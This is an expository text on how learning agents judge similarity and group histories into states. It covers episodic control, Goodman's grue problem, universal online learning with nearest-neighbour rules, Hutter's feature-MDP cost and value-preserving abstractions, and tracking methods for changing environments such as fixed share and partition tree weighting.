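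Episodic agents are attractive because they learn quickly. Pinto notes that many other methods need tens of millions of interactions, because they adjust a neural network in small steps. An episodic agent can use a good result as soon as it has stored it, but it has to keep every distinct situation in memory and search through them at each step.

Pinto tried to reduce this burden by merging similar situations. His agent shrank each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels, used a random projection to compress these 7,056 numbers into 128, and compared situations by the distance between the compressed versions. It merged a new situation with its nearest neighbour if both the distance between them and the difference in their rewards were below set limits, and otherwise stored it separately. The limit on the difference in reward matters because two screens can look almost the same but require different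 actions.

Pinto tested the agent on six Atari games for 10 million frames each, with only five runs per setting. When the agent merged only very similar situations, it needed less memory and its average scores did not fall significantly. But in *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*, any merging lowered the best scores. He suggests that very high scores in these games depend on fine details, such as the small projectiles in *Space Invaders*. In *River Raid*, where the player flies up a river, merging saved little memory. He suspects this is because the screen scrolls continuously, so every screen differs from the others in its pixels. The distance measure misses similarities that a person would notice, such as the same kind of riverbank appearing again.

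These tests were also easier than most real situations because the games involved no chance, as in earlier work on episodic control, so an agent that repeats its actions sees exactly the same screens again. When a situation and action recur, the original rule keeps the highest total reward the agent has ever had from them. In a game of chance, an agent using this rule would expect a lucky result every time. *When Do Differences Matter?* (Finton, 2004) proposes judging similarity by reward, so that two situations count as similar if the agent loses little by ignoring the difference between them.

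### Goodman's objection

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that past experience cannot tell us which similarities to rely on. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The same evidence can therefore lead us to predict that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, because the old ones were green, or blue, because the old ones were grue.

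Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, because its definition mentions a date, only to people who start with "green" and "blue". He defined "bleen" by swapping green and blue in the definition of grue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so our word would seem artificial to them. Goodman's solution was that we should rely on "green" because people have successfully used it in many past predictions. This describes our practice, but it doesn't prove that predictions using our words will keep succeeding.

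Goodman extended the attack to similarity itself in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, so each may choose a different pair as the most alike.

Counting all the properties that two things share does not show which things are more alike. Suppose there are only four offices, A, B, C and D, and belonging to any group of offices counts as a property. A and B share four properties because they both belong to four groups: the pair itself, the two groups of three that contain them both, and the group of all four. Every other pair also shares four. With n things, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count all pairs are equally similar. This resembles the no-free-lunch result, with properties in place of environments.

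Chater and Vitányi point out that if any computable measure of a suitable scale puts two items close together, information distance does too, up to a constant. In effect, it counts every similarity that a short program can describe, so nobody has to choose the properties directly. But which programs are short depends on the reference machine, and a machine with built-in commands for grue and bleen would need a longer program for green. Shepard's answer was that evolution may have given people and animals a suitable psychological space. If so, our sense of similarity worked in our ancestors' environments but may work less well elsewhere.

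### When any method can learn

A more general question is which sequences of inputs make learning possible at all, whatever measure of similarity a method uses. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) studies a learner that receives one input at a time, predicts its label and then sees the correct label. A fixed function, unknown to the learner, determines the labels without noise. The learner succeeds if its average error tends to zero with probability one, whatever the function is.

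His condition concerns only the inputs. It requires that, however we divide the possible inputs into a finite or infinite list of disjoint regions, the fraction of the first T steps that enter a region not visited before approaches zero as T grows.

Hanneke proved that no method can succeed without this condition. Suppose one step in ten takes the learner to a region it has never visited, and a coin toss decides whether each region is labelled 0 or 1. Earlier labels give the learner no information about a new region, so on average it gets half of these first visits wrong. Its error rate therefore never falls below about 5%, even if it remembers everything.

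The sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on fails the condition. If each integer is its own region, the inputs visit T regions in T steps. If a coin toss decides each integer's label, every prediction is a guess, so no method can learn every possible labelling. A learner can still do well if it assumes that the labels follow a pattern. For example, if they alternate between 0 and 1, Solomonoff's method will soon predict them.

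Random points between 0 and 1 also never repeat, with probability one, but they satisfy the condition. Suppose the regions are the upper half of the interval, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on. A thousand random points will typically fall in about 10 of these regions, and a million points in about 20. New regions also become rare under any other division, because a finite number of regions will cover, say, 99% of the interval. In the long run, new regions can then account for at most about 1% of the points, and the same argument works for any higher percentage below 100%.

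The points need to be random, because being close together is not enough. A fixed list of different points between 0 and 1 fails just as the integers do, however evenly the points fill the interval, because someone could choose a label for each point on the list. With random points, the labelling must be chosen before anyone knows which points will come up.

The condition also fails for an agent that uses its complete history as the input. If we divide histories by length, every step leads to a new region, so no method can learn every possible labelling of complete histories. An agent has to ignore part of its history or assume that some labellings are more likely than others. Goodman's "grue" illustrates why, since whether something counts as grue depends on the date. If the date is part of the input, the inputs never return to an old region. If it is not, the correct label for the same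 input can change, which Hanneke's theory excludes.

Some sequences satisfy the condition because new inputs become rare. One of Hanneke's examples shows one point once, a second point twice, a third point four times and so on. The first million steps contain only 20 different points, so a learner that memorises labels makes at most 20 mistakes in that time. But if the correct labels ever stop arriving, the learner has no labels for the points that appear later, and these soon make up nearly all of its inputs.

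### A nearest-neighbour rule that always works when learning is possible

Hanneke left open whether his condition is also sufficient, and whether a single method could succeed in every case where success is possible. He later offered $1,000 and $5,000 for solutions to these two problems. In *Universal Online Learning*, Blanchard (2022) proved that the answer to both is yes for bounded losses, where the loss from a single mistake can't exceed some fixed amount. Blanchard's method is a small change to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest earlier one.

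The ordinary nearest-neighbour rule learns any labelling of independent random points from a fixed distribution. It also learns simple labellings under much more general conditions. *Universal Online Learning with Bounded Loss* (2021) proves that, for any learnable sequence of numbers, the rule learns to tell which numbers fall within any given finite collection of intervals.

Blanchard found a learnable process on which the ordinary rule is still wrong almost all the time. The correct label is 1 for fractions whose denominator is a power of two, such as 3/8, and 0 for all other numbers. The process picks one of these fractions at random and then produces a run of other numbers that approach it. Each number is a quarter as far from the fraction as the previous one, so it is three times as far from the previous number as from the fraction. This makes the fraction the nearest neighbour every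 time, and the rule predicts 1 when the answer is 0. Later runs start from new fractions and gradually get longer, so the rule's error rate approaches 100%.

Taking a vote among several neighbours doesn't solve the problem in general. Blanchard built similar processes on which voting fails even if the number of neighbours grows with the amount of data, unless it grows almost as fast.

He solves this by having the learner delete each stored input once it has served as the nearest neighbour twice. In the example, the fraction causes two mistakes and is then deleted. The next number's nearest neighbour is then its predecessor, which has the correct label. The learner also mislabels the fraction itself, so it makes about three mistakes per run, and these become a smaller share of each run as the runs grow longer.

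Blanchard's theorem guarantees that the average error eventually reaches zero, but it sets no limit on how long this takes, and it can take a long time. The thousandth run begins after about 7,900 steps and is only about nine numbers long, so the learner still gets about a third of its predictions wrong.

The theorem also limits how much harm a poor measure of similarity can do. The condition on the inputs concerns regions, not distances, so the modified rule works with many different measures of distance. Suppose someone cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into a thousand pieces, shuffles them and measures all distances in the new order. The rule will still learn any labelling of random points. But if the label is 0 below one half and 1 above it, the learner has one boundary to find before the shuffle and probably hundreds after it. Goodman's question about which respects to compare therefore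 still matters for how quickly the learner succeeds.

### When mistakes can be arbitrarily costly

These results depend on a limit on how large an error can be. A prediction of repair costs, for example, could be wrong by any amount. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke, 2022) proves that without such a limit, a method can learn every labelling only if the inputs take finitely many different values, with probability one. In that case memorising is enough, because the learner makes at most one mistake per value and the total error is finite.

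Random points between 0 and 1 are no longer learnable. If the interval is divided into a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, the points keep landing in new regions, although more and more rarely. The region of width 2⁻ᵏ typically receives its first point after about 2ᵏ steps. Suppose the true value in each region is one of two numbers, chosen by a coin toss, and guessing the wrong one gives a loss of 4ᵏ. A wrong guess after 2ᵏ steps then adds about 2ᵏ to the average loss per step. Half of these first guesses are wrong, so the average never settles at zero. The full proof is harder because Blanchard and colleagues must show that every process with infinitely many different values reaches infinitely many regions of some division.

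With bounded losses, the learnable processes include all stationary ones and any process with a finite number of possible inputs, even if the frequencies of those inputs never converge. Hanneke gives the example of a process that alternates between two values in longer and longer blocks. But he also proves that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process is learnable if there are infinitely many possible inputs. A process might repeat the same two inputs for a million steps and then produce a new one at every step.

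## Hutter's method for treating different histories as the same state

A nearest-neighbour rule can predict only after someone has chosen a measure of distance. In 2009 Hutter proposed a way for an agent to learn from its own experience which differences matter. The agent sorts its histories into a small number of groups. Because these groups recur, it can predict by counting. The proposal centres on a formula for comparing possible groupings using only what the agent has seen so far.

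Which differences between images matter depends on the agent's purpose, so no fixed measure of similarity suits both the car driver and the buyer of a painting. A grouping that kept every detail anyone might care about would put each history in its own group, leaving no repeated states to learn from. Hutter therefore groups two images together if the difference between them does not help to predict the agent's rewards. This partly answers Goodman's objection that things are alike only in some respect, because the rewards determine which respects count.

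### Markov decision processes

Hutter wants the groups to behave like the states of a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, and the probabilities of the reward depend only on those two and the next state.

Counting works in an MDP with few states. Suppose the parcel robot's building has ten rooms, and the state consists of which room the robot is in and whether it has a parcel, so there are 20 states. If the robot has rolled forward from the mail room with a parcel 50 times and reached the corridor 45 times, it can estimate the probability of reaching the corridor as 0.9. Once it has these estimates for every state and action, it can calculate how to behave. The value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times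 the expected value of the next state, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Efficient algorithms solve these equations for all the states together.

Grouping situations carelessly can destroy this property. In an example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's action in state 1 determines whether it reaches state 2a or state 2b. The same next action leads to a different place from 2a than from 2b. If someone merges 2a and 2b, the result of that action depends on what the agent did in state 1, which the merged state does not record.

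### State maps

A state map Φ assigns a state to each history. Hutter gives several examples. In chess against an opponent whose strategy never changes, Φ can keep the current position and drop the moves that led to it. In classical physics, the positions of all objects at two consecutive moments are enough, because the velocities can be calculated from them. In a clinical trial with unknown success rates, the count of each outcome is enough, regardless of the order in which the outcomes occurred.

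For an agent with limited sensors, Φ can map the history to a belief, which gives the probability of each hidden situation the agent might be in. The map Φ(h) = h keeps the whole history and so loses no information, but it is useless for learning because its states never recur.

### The cost of a state map

Hutter compares maps by how well they let the agent compress its experience. A model that predicts a sequence well also gives a short code for it, because likely symbols can have short code words. The cost of a map is

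Cost(Φ) = bits for the states + bits for the rewards, given the states + bits for Φ itself.

The agent's actions are given, since the agent chose them. The formula does not include the observations, so a detailed camera image adds to the cost only if the map uses it to determine the state.

To calculate the bits for the states, the agent takes each combination of state and action and lists the states that followed. It treats each list as independent draws with fixed but unknown frequencies. A list of n entries, with m possible values for each, then takes about

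n × H + ½(m − 1) log n

bits, where logarithms are to base 2 and H is the entropy, the average number of bits per entry when the frequencies are known. The other term pays for writing down the frequencies. A list of n entries determines a frequency only to within about 1/√n, so ½ log n bits are enough for each one, and the last frequency follows from the rest. The agent codes the rewards in the same way, with a separate list for each combination of state, action and next state.

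Minimizing the total code length rules out both extremes. If Φ puts every history into one state, the states take no bits to code, but the map hides any pattern in the rewards, so the rewards take many bits. A very detailed map may predict the rewards well, but its many states take many bits to code. When Φ(h) = h, no state ever recurs, so there are no frequencies to estimate and the code breaks down.

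Hutter's earlier version of the method, in *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), did not include the bits for Φ. He added them to break ties between maps that agree on every history so far and differ only on longer ones. For example, one map might always treat two rooms alike, while another does so only until next January. Both fit the record equally well, just as "green" and "grue" do, and the added bits favour the map with the shorter description. As with Solomonoff's weights, that preference is an assumption and depends on the language used to describe the maps.

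### How the best map depends on the amount of experience

Hutter illustrates the cost with an agent that has only one action, so it only has to predict. Each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The reward is twice the second-to-last observation plus the last one. For example, if the last two observations are 1 and 0, the reward is 2. The candidate maps keep only the last k observations. Hutter simplifies the code so that rewards depend only on the current state, and he leaves out the bits for Φ.

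With no memory, there is one state and the four rewards look equally likely, so each takes 2 bits to encode. After n steps, the total code length is about 2n + 1.5 log n bits, where the last term is the number of bits needed to encode three reward frequencies.

With a memory of one observation, the agent can narrow the reward down to two values, which saves 1 bit per step. But the state is now a coin flip, and coding it takes 1 bit per step, which cancels the saving. This map also has more frequencies to encode, and the total code length is about 2n + 4 log(n/2).

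With a memory of two observations, the state determines the reward, so the only bits needed for rewards are those that record their frequencies. The states still take only 1 bit per step, because half of each new state is known from the old one. But the agent has to write down 24 numbers, because each of the four states has three frequencies for the next state and three for the reward. The total code length is about n + 12 log(n/4). The same calculation for three observations gives n + 40 log(n/8).

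| Observations remembered | Cost after 16 steps | After 32 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 bits | 71.5 bits | 2,015 bits |
| 1 | 44 bits | 80 bits | 2,036 bits |
| 2 | 40 bits | 68 bits | 1,096 bits |
| 3 | 56 bits | 112 bits | 1,279 bits |

After 16 steps, the map with no memory gives the shortest code, although the rewards depend on two observations. Each of the four states has occurred only about four times by then, which is too little data to justify encoding 24 frequencies. After 32 steps, the correct map gives the shortest code, and its advantage keeps growing, even though the environment has not changed. Whether an agent should treat two histories as the same therefore depends on how much it has seen as well as on the environment.

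The formulas leave out small constant terms, so the exact crossing point is uncertain. Hutter also describes a code for processes in which many transitions never happen. It uses one bit to mark whether each possible transition or reward occurs, and records frequencies only for those that do. With this code, the two code lengths are about 43 and 52 bits after 16 steps, and 76.5 and 70 bits after 32, so the order again reverses between 16 and 32 steps.

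### Searching for a good map

The agent also needs a way to search for maps with a short code length, meaning that few bits are needed to encode the states and rewards, since there are too many maps to try them all. Hutter's simplest method makes small random changes to the current map, either splitting a state in two or merging two states. The agent keeps any change that shortens the code. If a change lengthens the code by c bits, the agent still keeps it with probability 2⁻ᶜ, so it accepts an increase of 3 bits one time in eight. This helps it escape from maps that no single change would improve. A map can use more of the history in some cases than in others. For example, the agent might ignore everything before the last observation if that observation was 0, but also check the previous one or two if it was 1.

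The agent must also explore, because the quality of its map depends on its experience. If a doctor's first patient recovers on treatment A and the second dies on treatment B, a doctor who always picks the treatment with the better record will never find out whether B failed by chance. Hutter's agent imagines an extra state with a very high reward and assumes that every action has some chance of leading there. The assumed chance shrinks each time the agent tries an action, so it tends to choose the actions it has tried least.

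*Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (2010) gives a theorem that supports choosing maps by cost, under strong conditions. The theorem assumes a finite list of maps with bounded memory and an environment generated by a finite machine with bounded memory. If the process is ergodic and the agent's action frequencies settle down, then after some finite time a revised version of the cost selects a map whose estimated probabilities converge to those of the optimal model. The theorem doesn't determine how long this takes or how the agent should choose its actions.

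A map that gives a shorter code can lead to worse actions. Suppose a light turns red or green at random before each step, and the robot gets a reward of 1 if it goes through the door of that colour and 0 otherwise. While the robot picks doors at random, a map that ignores the light needs about 1 bit per step to code the rewards and none to code the states. A map that records the light predicts every reward, but coding the light takes 1 bit per step. After 1,000 steps, the total code lengths are about 1,009 bits for the first map and 1,044 for the second, not counting the maps themselves. By this measure the robot should ignore the light, although watching it would double its reward.

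Hutter proposed the revised cost because he suspected that the original penalises large numbers of states too heavily. The revised cost sums over all possible sequences of states instead of coding the actual one. This would not help with the light, because the rewards still can't be predicted from the robot's actions alone. Hutter says it is an open problem whether the revised cost is the right criterion.

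*Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) used another extension of the cost and then applied standard MDP algorithms to the resulting states. Some of its maps calculate the next state from the current state and the next observation, so the agent does not have to reread its whole history at every step.

### Grouping histories by the value of actions

Another approach is to ask what an agent needs to act well. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, summarise a 2006 classification of groupings by what they preserve. The strictest preserve the rewards and the probabilities of moving between groups. A common version of this requirement is called bisimulation. Looser groupings preserve only the value of each action, and the loosest preserve only which action the agent takes. Looser requirements allow larger groups and so fewer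 states.

In 2014 Hutter proved that it is enough for the map to preserve the values of actions. The optimal value of an action, written Q*, is the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the light example, going through the red door has a different Q* when the light is red than when it is green, so a map that preserves Q* must assign the two cases to different states.

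Histories can have the same action values but quite different futures. Hutter gives an example with four situations in which the agent's actions make no difference. With γ = 0.9, situation A gives a reward of 0.24 and then leads, with equal probability, to a situation with value 4.74 or one with value 5.26. Situation B gives no reward and always leads to a situation with value 5.26. A and B both have value 4.74, since 0.24 + 0.9 × 5.00 and 0.9 × 5.26 are equal up to rounding. The other two situations both have value 5.26. Bisimulation would keep A and B separate. Merging situations of equal value leaves two states, but the result is not an MDP, because the probability of moving from one state to the other depends on whether the agent is in A or B.

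Hutter's theorem limits how much an agent can lose from such a merger. The agent can construct an ordinary MDP on the merged states by averaging over the histories in each one, then calculate the best action for each state as if this MDP were the real environment. If histories in the same state always have Q* values within δ of each other, the resulting policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ)² compared with acting optimally.

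This leads to a limit on the number of states that any environment requires. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every action value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). We can divide this range into small intervals and put two histories in the same state if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval. To lose at most ε in total, an agent needs no more than

(3 / (ε(1 − γ)³))^(number of actions)

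states. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is (3/0.001)² = 3,000², or 9 million states. Total rewards can't exceed 10 in this case, so ε = 1 allows a loss of a tenth of the maximum. The intervals are 0.005 wide, so there are about 2,000 for each action and about 4 million combinations. The simpler formula rounds this up. The bound is the same for a game with a few positions and for a world that never repeats an observation, and it holds even if the rules of the environment change with time.

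The bound increases rapidly with the number of actions. With ten actions instead of two, it is about 6 × 10³⁴. Majeed addresses this by replacing a choice among many actions with a series of two-way choices. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does the same. A choice among eight actions becomes three two-way choices, so each step has only two actions, but there are three times as many steps.

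### When the best action is not enough

Histories cannot always share a state just because the same action is best in all of them. Hutter gives a counterexample with two situations, one poor and one rich, and an agent that maximizes only its next reward. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in the poor situation and 1 in the rich one, while action β gives 0 and ½, so α is always better. But α always leads to the poor situation, while β leads to each situation half the time.

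If the agent merges the two situations, it can only compare averages. An agent that keeps choosing α is always in the poor situation and earns 1/6 per step. One that keeps choosing β earns 0 half the time and ½ the other half, for an average of ¼ per step. β therefore looks better in the merged model, although it is the worse action in both situations. Hutter gives similar examples for every discount factor.

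Hutter proved that the error disappears if histories share a state only when they have the same best action and exactly the same optimal value. He could not show that nearly equal values lead to only a small loss. If they do, the number of states would grow only in proportion to the number of actions.

### Learning without knowing the values in advance

These maps depend on Q*, which the agent is trying to learn. An agent that already knew the value of every action after every history could simply take the best one and would not need the states, as Hutter acknowledges. The bound limits the number of states but not the difficulty of finding the map, which can be serious. In the game with the hidden gun, a map based on optimal values would put the history just before round 13 in a different state from the earlier ones, because saying yes is now deadly. But the player cannot learn to make that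 distinction from the first twelve rounds.

Hutter starts with a large class of possible maps that includes at least one good one, and uses a learning method that favours it. The agent has to compare maps with each other because it can't judge a map by checking whether its value equations hold. The equations for the merged states always have an exact solution, even if there is only one state. The coarser map is preferable if merging two states leaves the calculated action values and best actions unchanged. If they change, the agent may need to keep the states separate. Hutter worked out this comparison for unlimited data but only sketched how to extend it to a finite history.

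Learning is easier once the agent has a suitable map from histories to states. Hutter shows that ordinary counting estimates the averaged MDP correctly in the long run, even if the merged process is not an MDP. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and some mild statistical conditions must hold. This result may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs often work outside them. Majeed later proved a convergence result for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adjusts its estimate of an action's value after each reward. It also converged when he ran it on two small non-Markov examples. In one of them, the process depends on the complete history, and he grouped the histories into three states.

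### Using the same states in larger tasks

Grouping histories can also help an agent in tasks larger than those it has practised. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version of the children's game "hot and cold". An agent searches for a goal on an infinite grid by moving up, down, left or right. It can't see its position and learns only whether its last step took it closer to the goal or farther from it.

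With four moves and two possible signals, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible histories after ten steps, but the agent needs to distinguish only eight directions of movement. If a step to the right made it warmer, the goal lies to the right, and the agent can keep going until it gets colder. This rule does not depend on the distance to the goal, so an agent that learned it within three steps of the goal can also use it from a hundred steps away.

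Mustakim and Lehnert prove that an agent that treats every history separately can lose a lot of reward if it often meets histories it has not seen before. Because it can visit only finitely many of the infinitely many possible histories in a finite time, they conclude that it can learn to act well after all of them only if it groups them into a finite number of states. They also derive a limit on the reward lost in a new task, with one part due to merging histories that differ and the other due to having too little data about each state. Using fewer states reduces the second part, but helps overall only if the merged histories do not differ too much. They assume that the agent has a suitable map from histories to states, and leave the design of agents that learn one to future work.

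### States learned by neural networks

Many current agents let a neural network summarise the history. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common method for Atari games, which is to give the agent the last few screens together. This is the same kind of map as in Hutter's coin-flip example, and the designer chooses how many observations to keep. Other agents use a recurrent network, which updates a list of numbers after every observation. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such networks replace exact beliefs about the hidden situation, which take too much computation to work out. These lists of numbers need not repeat exactly, so the agent relies on the network to respond similarly to similar lists.

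The designer still has to decide what the network's summary should preserve. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) trains the summary to answer questions. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) applies bisimulation to histories. It uses one network to encode the history and others to predict the next summary and the reward. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) starts from images and also predicts the next summary, but its experiments do not use the predicted rewards.

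A network that only has to predict its own next summary can succeed by giving almost every observation the same summary. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls this representation collapse. It is close to the extreme case of a map that sends every history to one state, so that the states take no bits to code. Hutter's cost function guards against this by adding the bits needed to code the rewards that such a map fails to predict. LeWorldModel, a recent system, instead pushes the summaries to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

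Networks can also retain irrelevant information. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports experiments in which an agent had to reach a certain horizontal position while irrelevant noise varied in the background. A network trained for bisimulation mostly ignored the noise when it was independent from one step to the next, but recorded it when each value resembled the previous one, as with clouds drifting past a window. This is probably because part of the network predicts the next summary, and such noise is partly predictable. The extra states would increase Hutter's cost function, however predictable they were, because they would lengthen the code for the states without shortening the code for the rewards.

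### State maps for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models usually reread their entire history before each action. The history contains everything they might need, but it may eventually grow too long for the model. Chittepu and colleagues replaced it with a short state that an ordinary Python program updates after each step, using the previous state, the last action and the new observation. The language model, which they did not retrain, received only its instructions and this state.

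They searched for good programs with a genetic algorithm, using a language model to propose changes to existing programs and combine parts of them. They judged each program by how often the agent completed its tasks and how much text it had to read. A program could not reduce the success rate by more than a set fraction. The agent did not have to take the same actions as before, because many tasks have several solutions. They prove that this looser requirement never needs a longer state than matching the original agent's behaviour would, and it may allow a shorter one.

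Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on ten types of task in two text-based environments, ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, and ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. The programs reduced the average amount of text the agent read by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld. Over three evaluation runs, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3). This is not a clear change in success, and a small loss is still possible. The method does not guarantee the shortest possible state, and a state that suits one language model may not suit another.

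Testing programs in this way requires attempting tasks many times. Hutter's agent has only one life, so it compares maps on the history it already has. Because it keeps that history, it can reclassify everything it has seen if it later finds a better map. An agent that uses one of the Python programs discards the original text as it goes, so it can't recover a detail the program ignored if that detail later turns out to matter.

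## Prediction when the rules change without notice

An agent that has grouped its histories into states can predict by counting, but its counts become misleading if the probabilities change. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time for 100 tosses and 10% of the time after that. If the tosses match these rates exactly, the first 110 contain 91 heads. An agent that averages all of them puts the chance of heads at about 83%, while one that uses only the last ten correctly puts it at 10%.

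The short memory makes the agent's estimate less accurate when the coin stays the same. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives exactly nine heads in ten tosses only 39% of the time. It gives ten heads 35% of the time and eight or fewer 26% of the time. The ten-toss estimate therefore has a typical error of about 9 percentage points, however long the agent watches. The average of all tosses has a typical error of 3 points after 100 tosses and 1 point after 1,000.

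The best window length depends on how often the coin changes, which the agent usually doesn't know. The agent can instead consider several hypotheses about what has changed and when, and shift weight between them as evidence comes in.

### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, study an agent that combines the predictions of n "experts", which can be any prediction rules. The agent gives each expert a weight and predicts with the weighted average. After each outcome it multiplies every expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to that outcome, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. In their fixed share method, each expert then passes a small fraction α of its weight to the others. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives this step as

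new weight of expert i = (1 − α) × wᵢ + α/(n − 1) × (total weight of the other experts),

where wᵢ is the weight after Bayes' rule.

Suppose the first expert always predicts heads with probability 90% and the second with probability 10%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first expert by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. Without sharing, the odds after 90 heads and 10 tails are 9⁸⁰ to 1, or about 10⁷⁶ to 1. When the coin changes, the agent needs another 100 tosses to get back to even odds. With sharing at α = 1%, the second expert's weight never falls below 1%. Two tails in a row raise it to about a half, and a third raises it to about nine tenths.

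Sharing also costs something when nothing changes. The second expert keeps a weight of about 1%, so the agent predicts heads with a probability of about 89.2% instead of 90%. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, derive a limit on the total cost. Compare the agent with someone who knew in advance when the k changes would come in T steps and which expert to follow after each. With log loss, the agent's total loss is higher by at most

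(k + 1) log n + k log(1/α) + (T − k − 1) log(1/(1 − α))

bits, with logarithms to base 2. The first term pays for finding the right expert in each segment, the second for the changes, and the third for sharing weight at all the steps where nothing changed. For 200 tosses with one change and α = 1/199, the limit is about 11 bits. Without sharing, the agent would lose about 254 bits if the tosses matched the two rates exactly.

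The best value of α is roughly the fraction of steps at which a change occurs. With α = 0, fixed share becomes ordinary Bayesian averaging, as *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) points out, and with α = 1 it uses the same weights at every step and learns nothing. An agent can also learn α as it goes. Bousquet shows in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* that this adds no more loss than estimating the bias of a coin, which is about 11 bits over a million steps. His method needs memory that grows with the length of the sequence.

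### Partition tree weighting

Fixed share needs a list of experts in advance. An agent that doesn't know which biases are possible has to estimate each one from data and decide which data belong together. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) averages over many ways of cutting time into segments. Within each segment, a simple "base model" starts from scratch and learns as if the rules were constant.

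The base model for coin tosses is the KT estimator, which predicts heads with probability (heads so far + ½)/(tosses so far + 1). This probability starts at ½ and rises to ¾ after one head. Over n tosses, the estimator's total log loss is at most ½ log n + 1 bits higher than that of someone who knew the coin's bias.

Averaging over every possible way of cutting up n steps takes time proportional to n². Veness and colleagues consider only cuts made by repeated halving. A block of four steps can stay whole or split into two halves, and each half can stay whole or split again, which gives five possibilities. There are 26 for eight steps and 458,330 for 32. Each decision to split or not has probability ½, so the uncut block gets half the total weight and long segments have an advantage. The probability of a block's data is then

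½ × (probability under one base model) + ½ × (probability of first half) × (probability of second half),

where the same formula gives the probability of each half. This shortcut makes the running time proportional to n log n and the memory to log n.

Suppose four tosses give heads, heads, tails, tails. A single KT estimator gives this sequence a probability of 0.023. Each half has a probability of 0.3125, so the formula gives ½ × 0.023 + ½ × 0.3125², or about 0.061. The probability that the coin changed after the second toss rises from 50% to 81%.

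A change rarely falls on a halfway point. In a block of 128 tosses, a cut after toss 100 requires six segments: 1–64, 65–96, 97–100, 101–104, 105–112 and 113–128. The 11 decisions that produce them add 11 bits to the loss, and learning the bias six times adds at most 17 more, so the total loss is at most 28 bits higher than with full knowledge of the coin. A single KT estimator would lose about 51 bits if three of the last 28 tosses were heads. In general, a change may require up to log n + 1 segments, rounding log n up, so the upper bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to the number of true segments times (log n)².

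Veness and colleagues tested the method on artificial coin tosses with random biases and random change points, averaging over 50 runs. It did noticeably better than its competitors when there were few changes, but a slower method was slightly better when there were many. They also used it inside a file-compression program on the 18 files of the Calgary Corpus, a standard test set. Compared with the plain KT estimator, the method reduced a file of geophysical data from 4.38 to 4.20 bits per byte, but one of the books stayed at 2.17. A version of the KT estimator that gradually reduces old counts beat the method on only two files, by 0.01 bits per byte each. Apparently, either most of the text files contain few changes that the method can exploit, or the rest of the compression program already handles them.

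### Recalling earlier rules

Partition tree weighting restarts its base model after every change, even when an earlier rule returns. If a building has a weekday and a weekend timetable, a robot using this method must relearn both every week. *The Forget-me-not Process* (Milan, Veness and colleagues, 2016) adds a memory of earlier models.

When a segment ends, Milan and colleagues' method finds the stored model that predicted it best, updates a copy with the segment's data and stores the copy. At the start of a new segment, a fresh base model gets half the weight and the stored models share the rest. If an old rule has returned, the matching model soon gains most of the weight. If the rule is new, the fresh model's reduced weight adds at most one bit of loss per segment. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) gives a bound of order (S + 1)(log T)² on the extra log loss for S changes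 in T steps, provided the base model's own extra loss grows only logarithmically. Milan and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is no stronger when rules return, so the evidence that storing old models helps comes from experiments.

In one experiment, an opponent secretly picked one of seven biased coins, tossed it an average of about 200 times, and then picked again. Over 5,000 tosses, the plain KT estimator's total log loss was 784 nats above the minimum (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Partition tree weighting reduced this to 157 and Forget-Me-Not to 148. Forget-Me-Not's memory helped only a little, probably because a KT estimator learns a coin's bias quickly anyway.

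Memory made more difference when learning was slow. Milan and colleagues also tested the methods on a long series of handwritten digits, in runs of about 300 images of the same digit, with a neural network as the base model. The average loss per image was 94.1 nats for the network alone and the same with partition tree weighting, because a network that restarts after every change has too little time to learn. Forget-Me-Not reduced the loss to 86.1. Separate networks trained in advance on each digit, with the right one chosen for each run, had a loss of 82.8, so Forget-Me-Not closed about 70% of the gap between the single network and the pretrained ones. Milan and colleagues limited the number of stored models to keep the running time practical, and this limit made no significant difference in the coin experiment.

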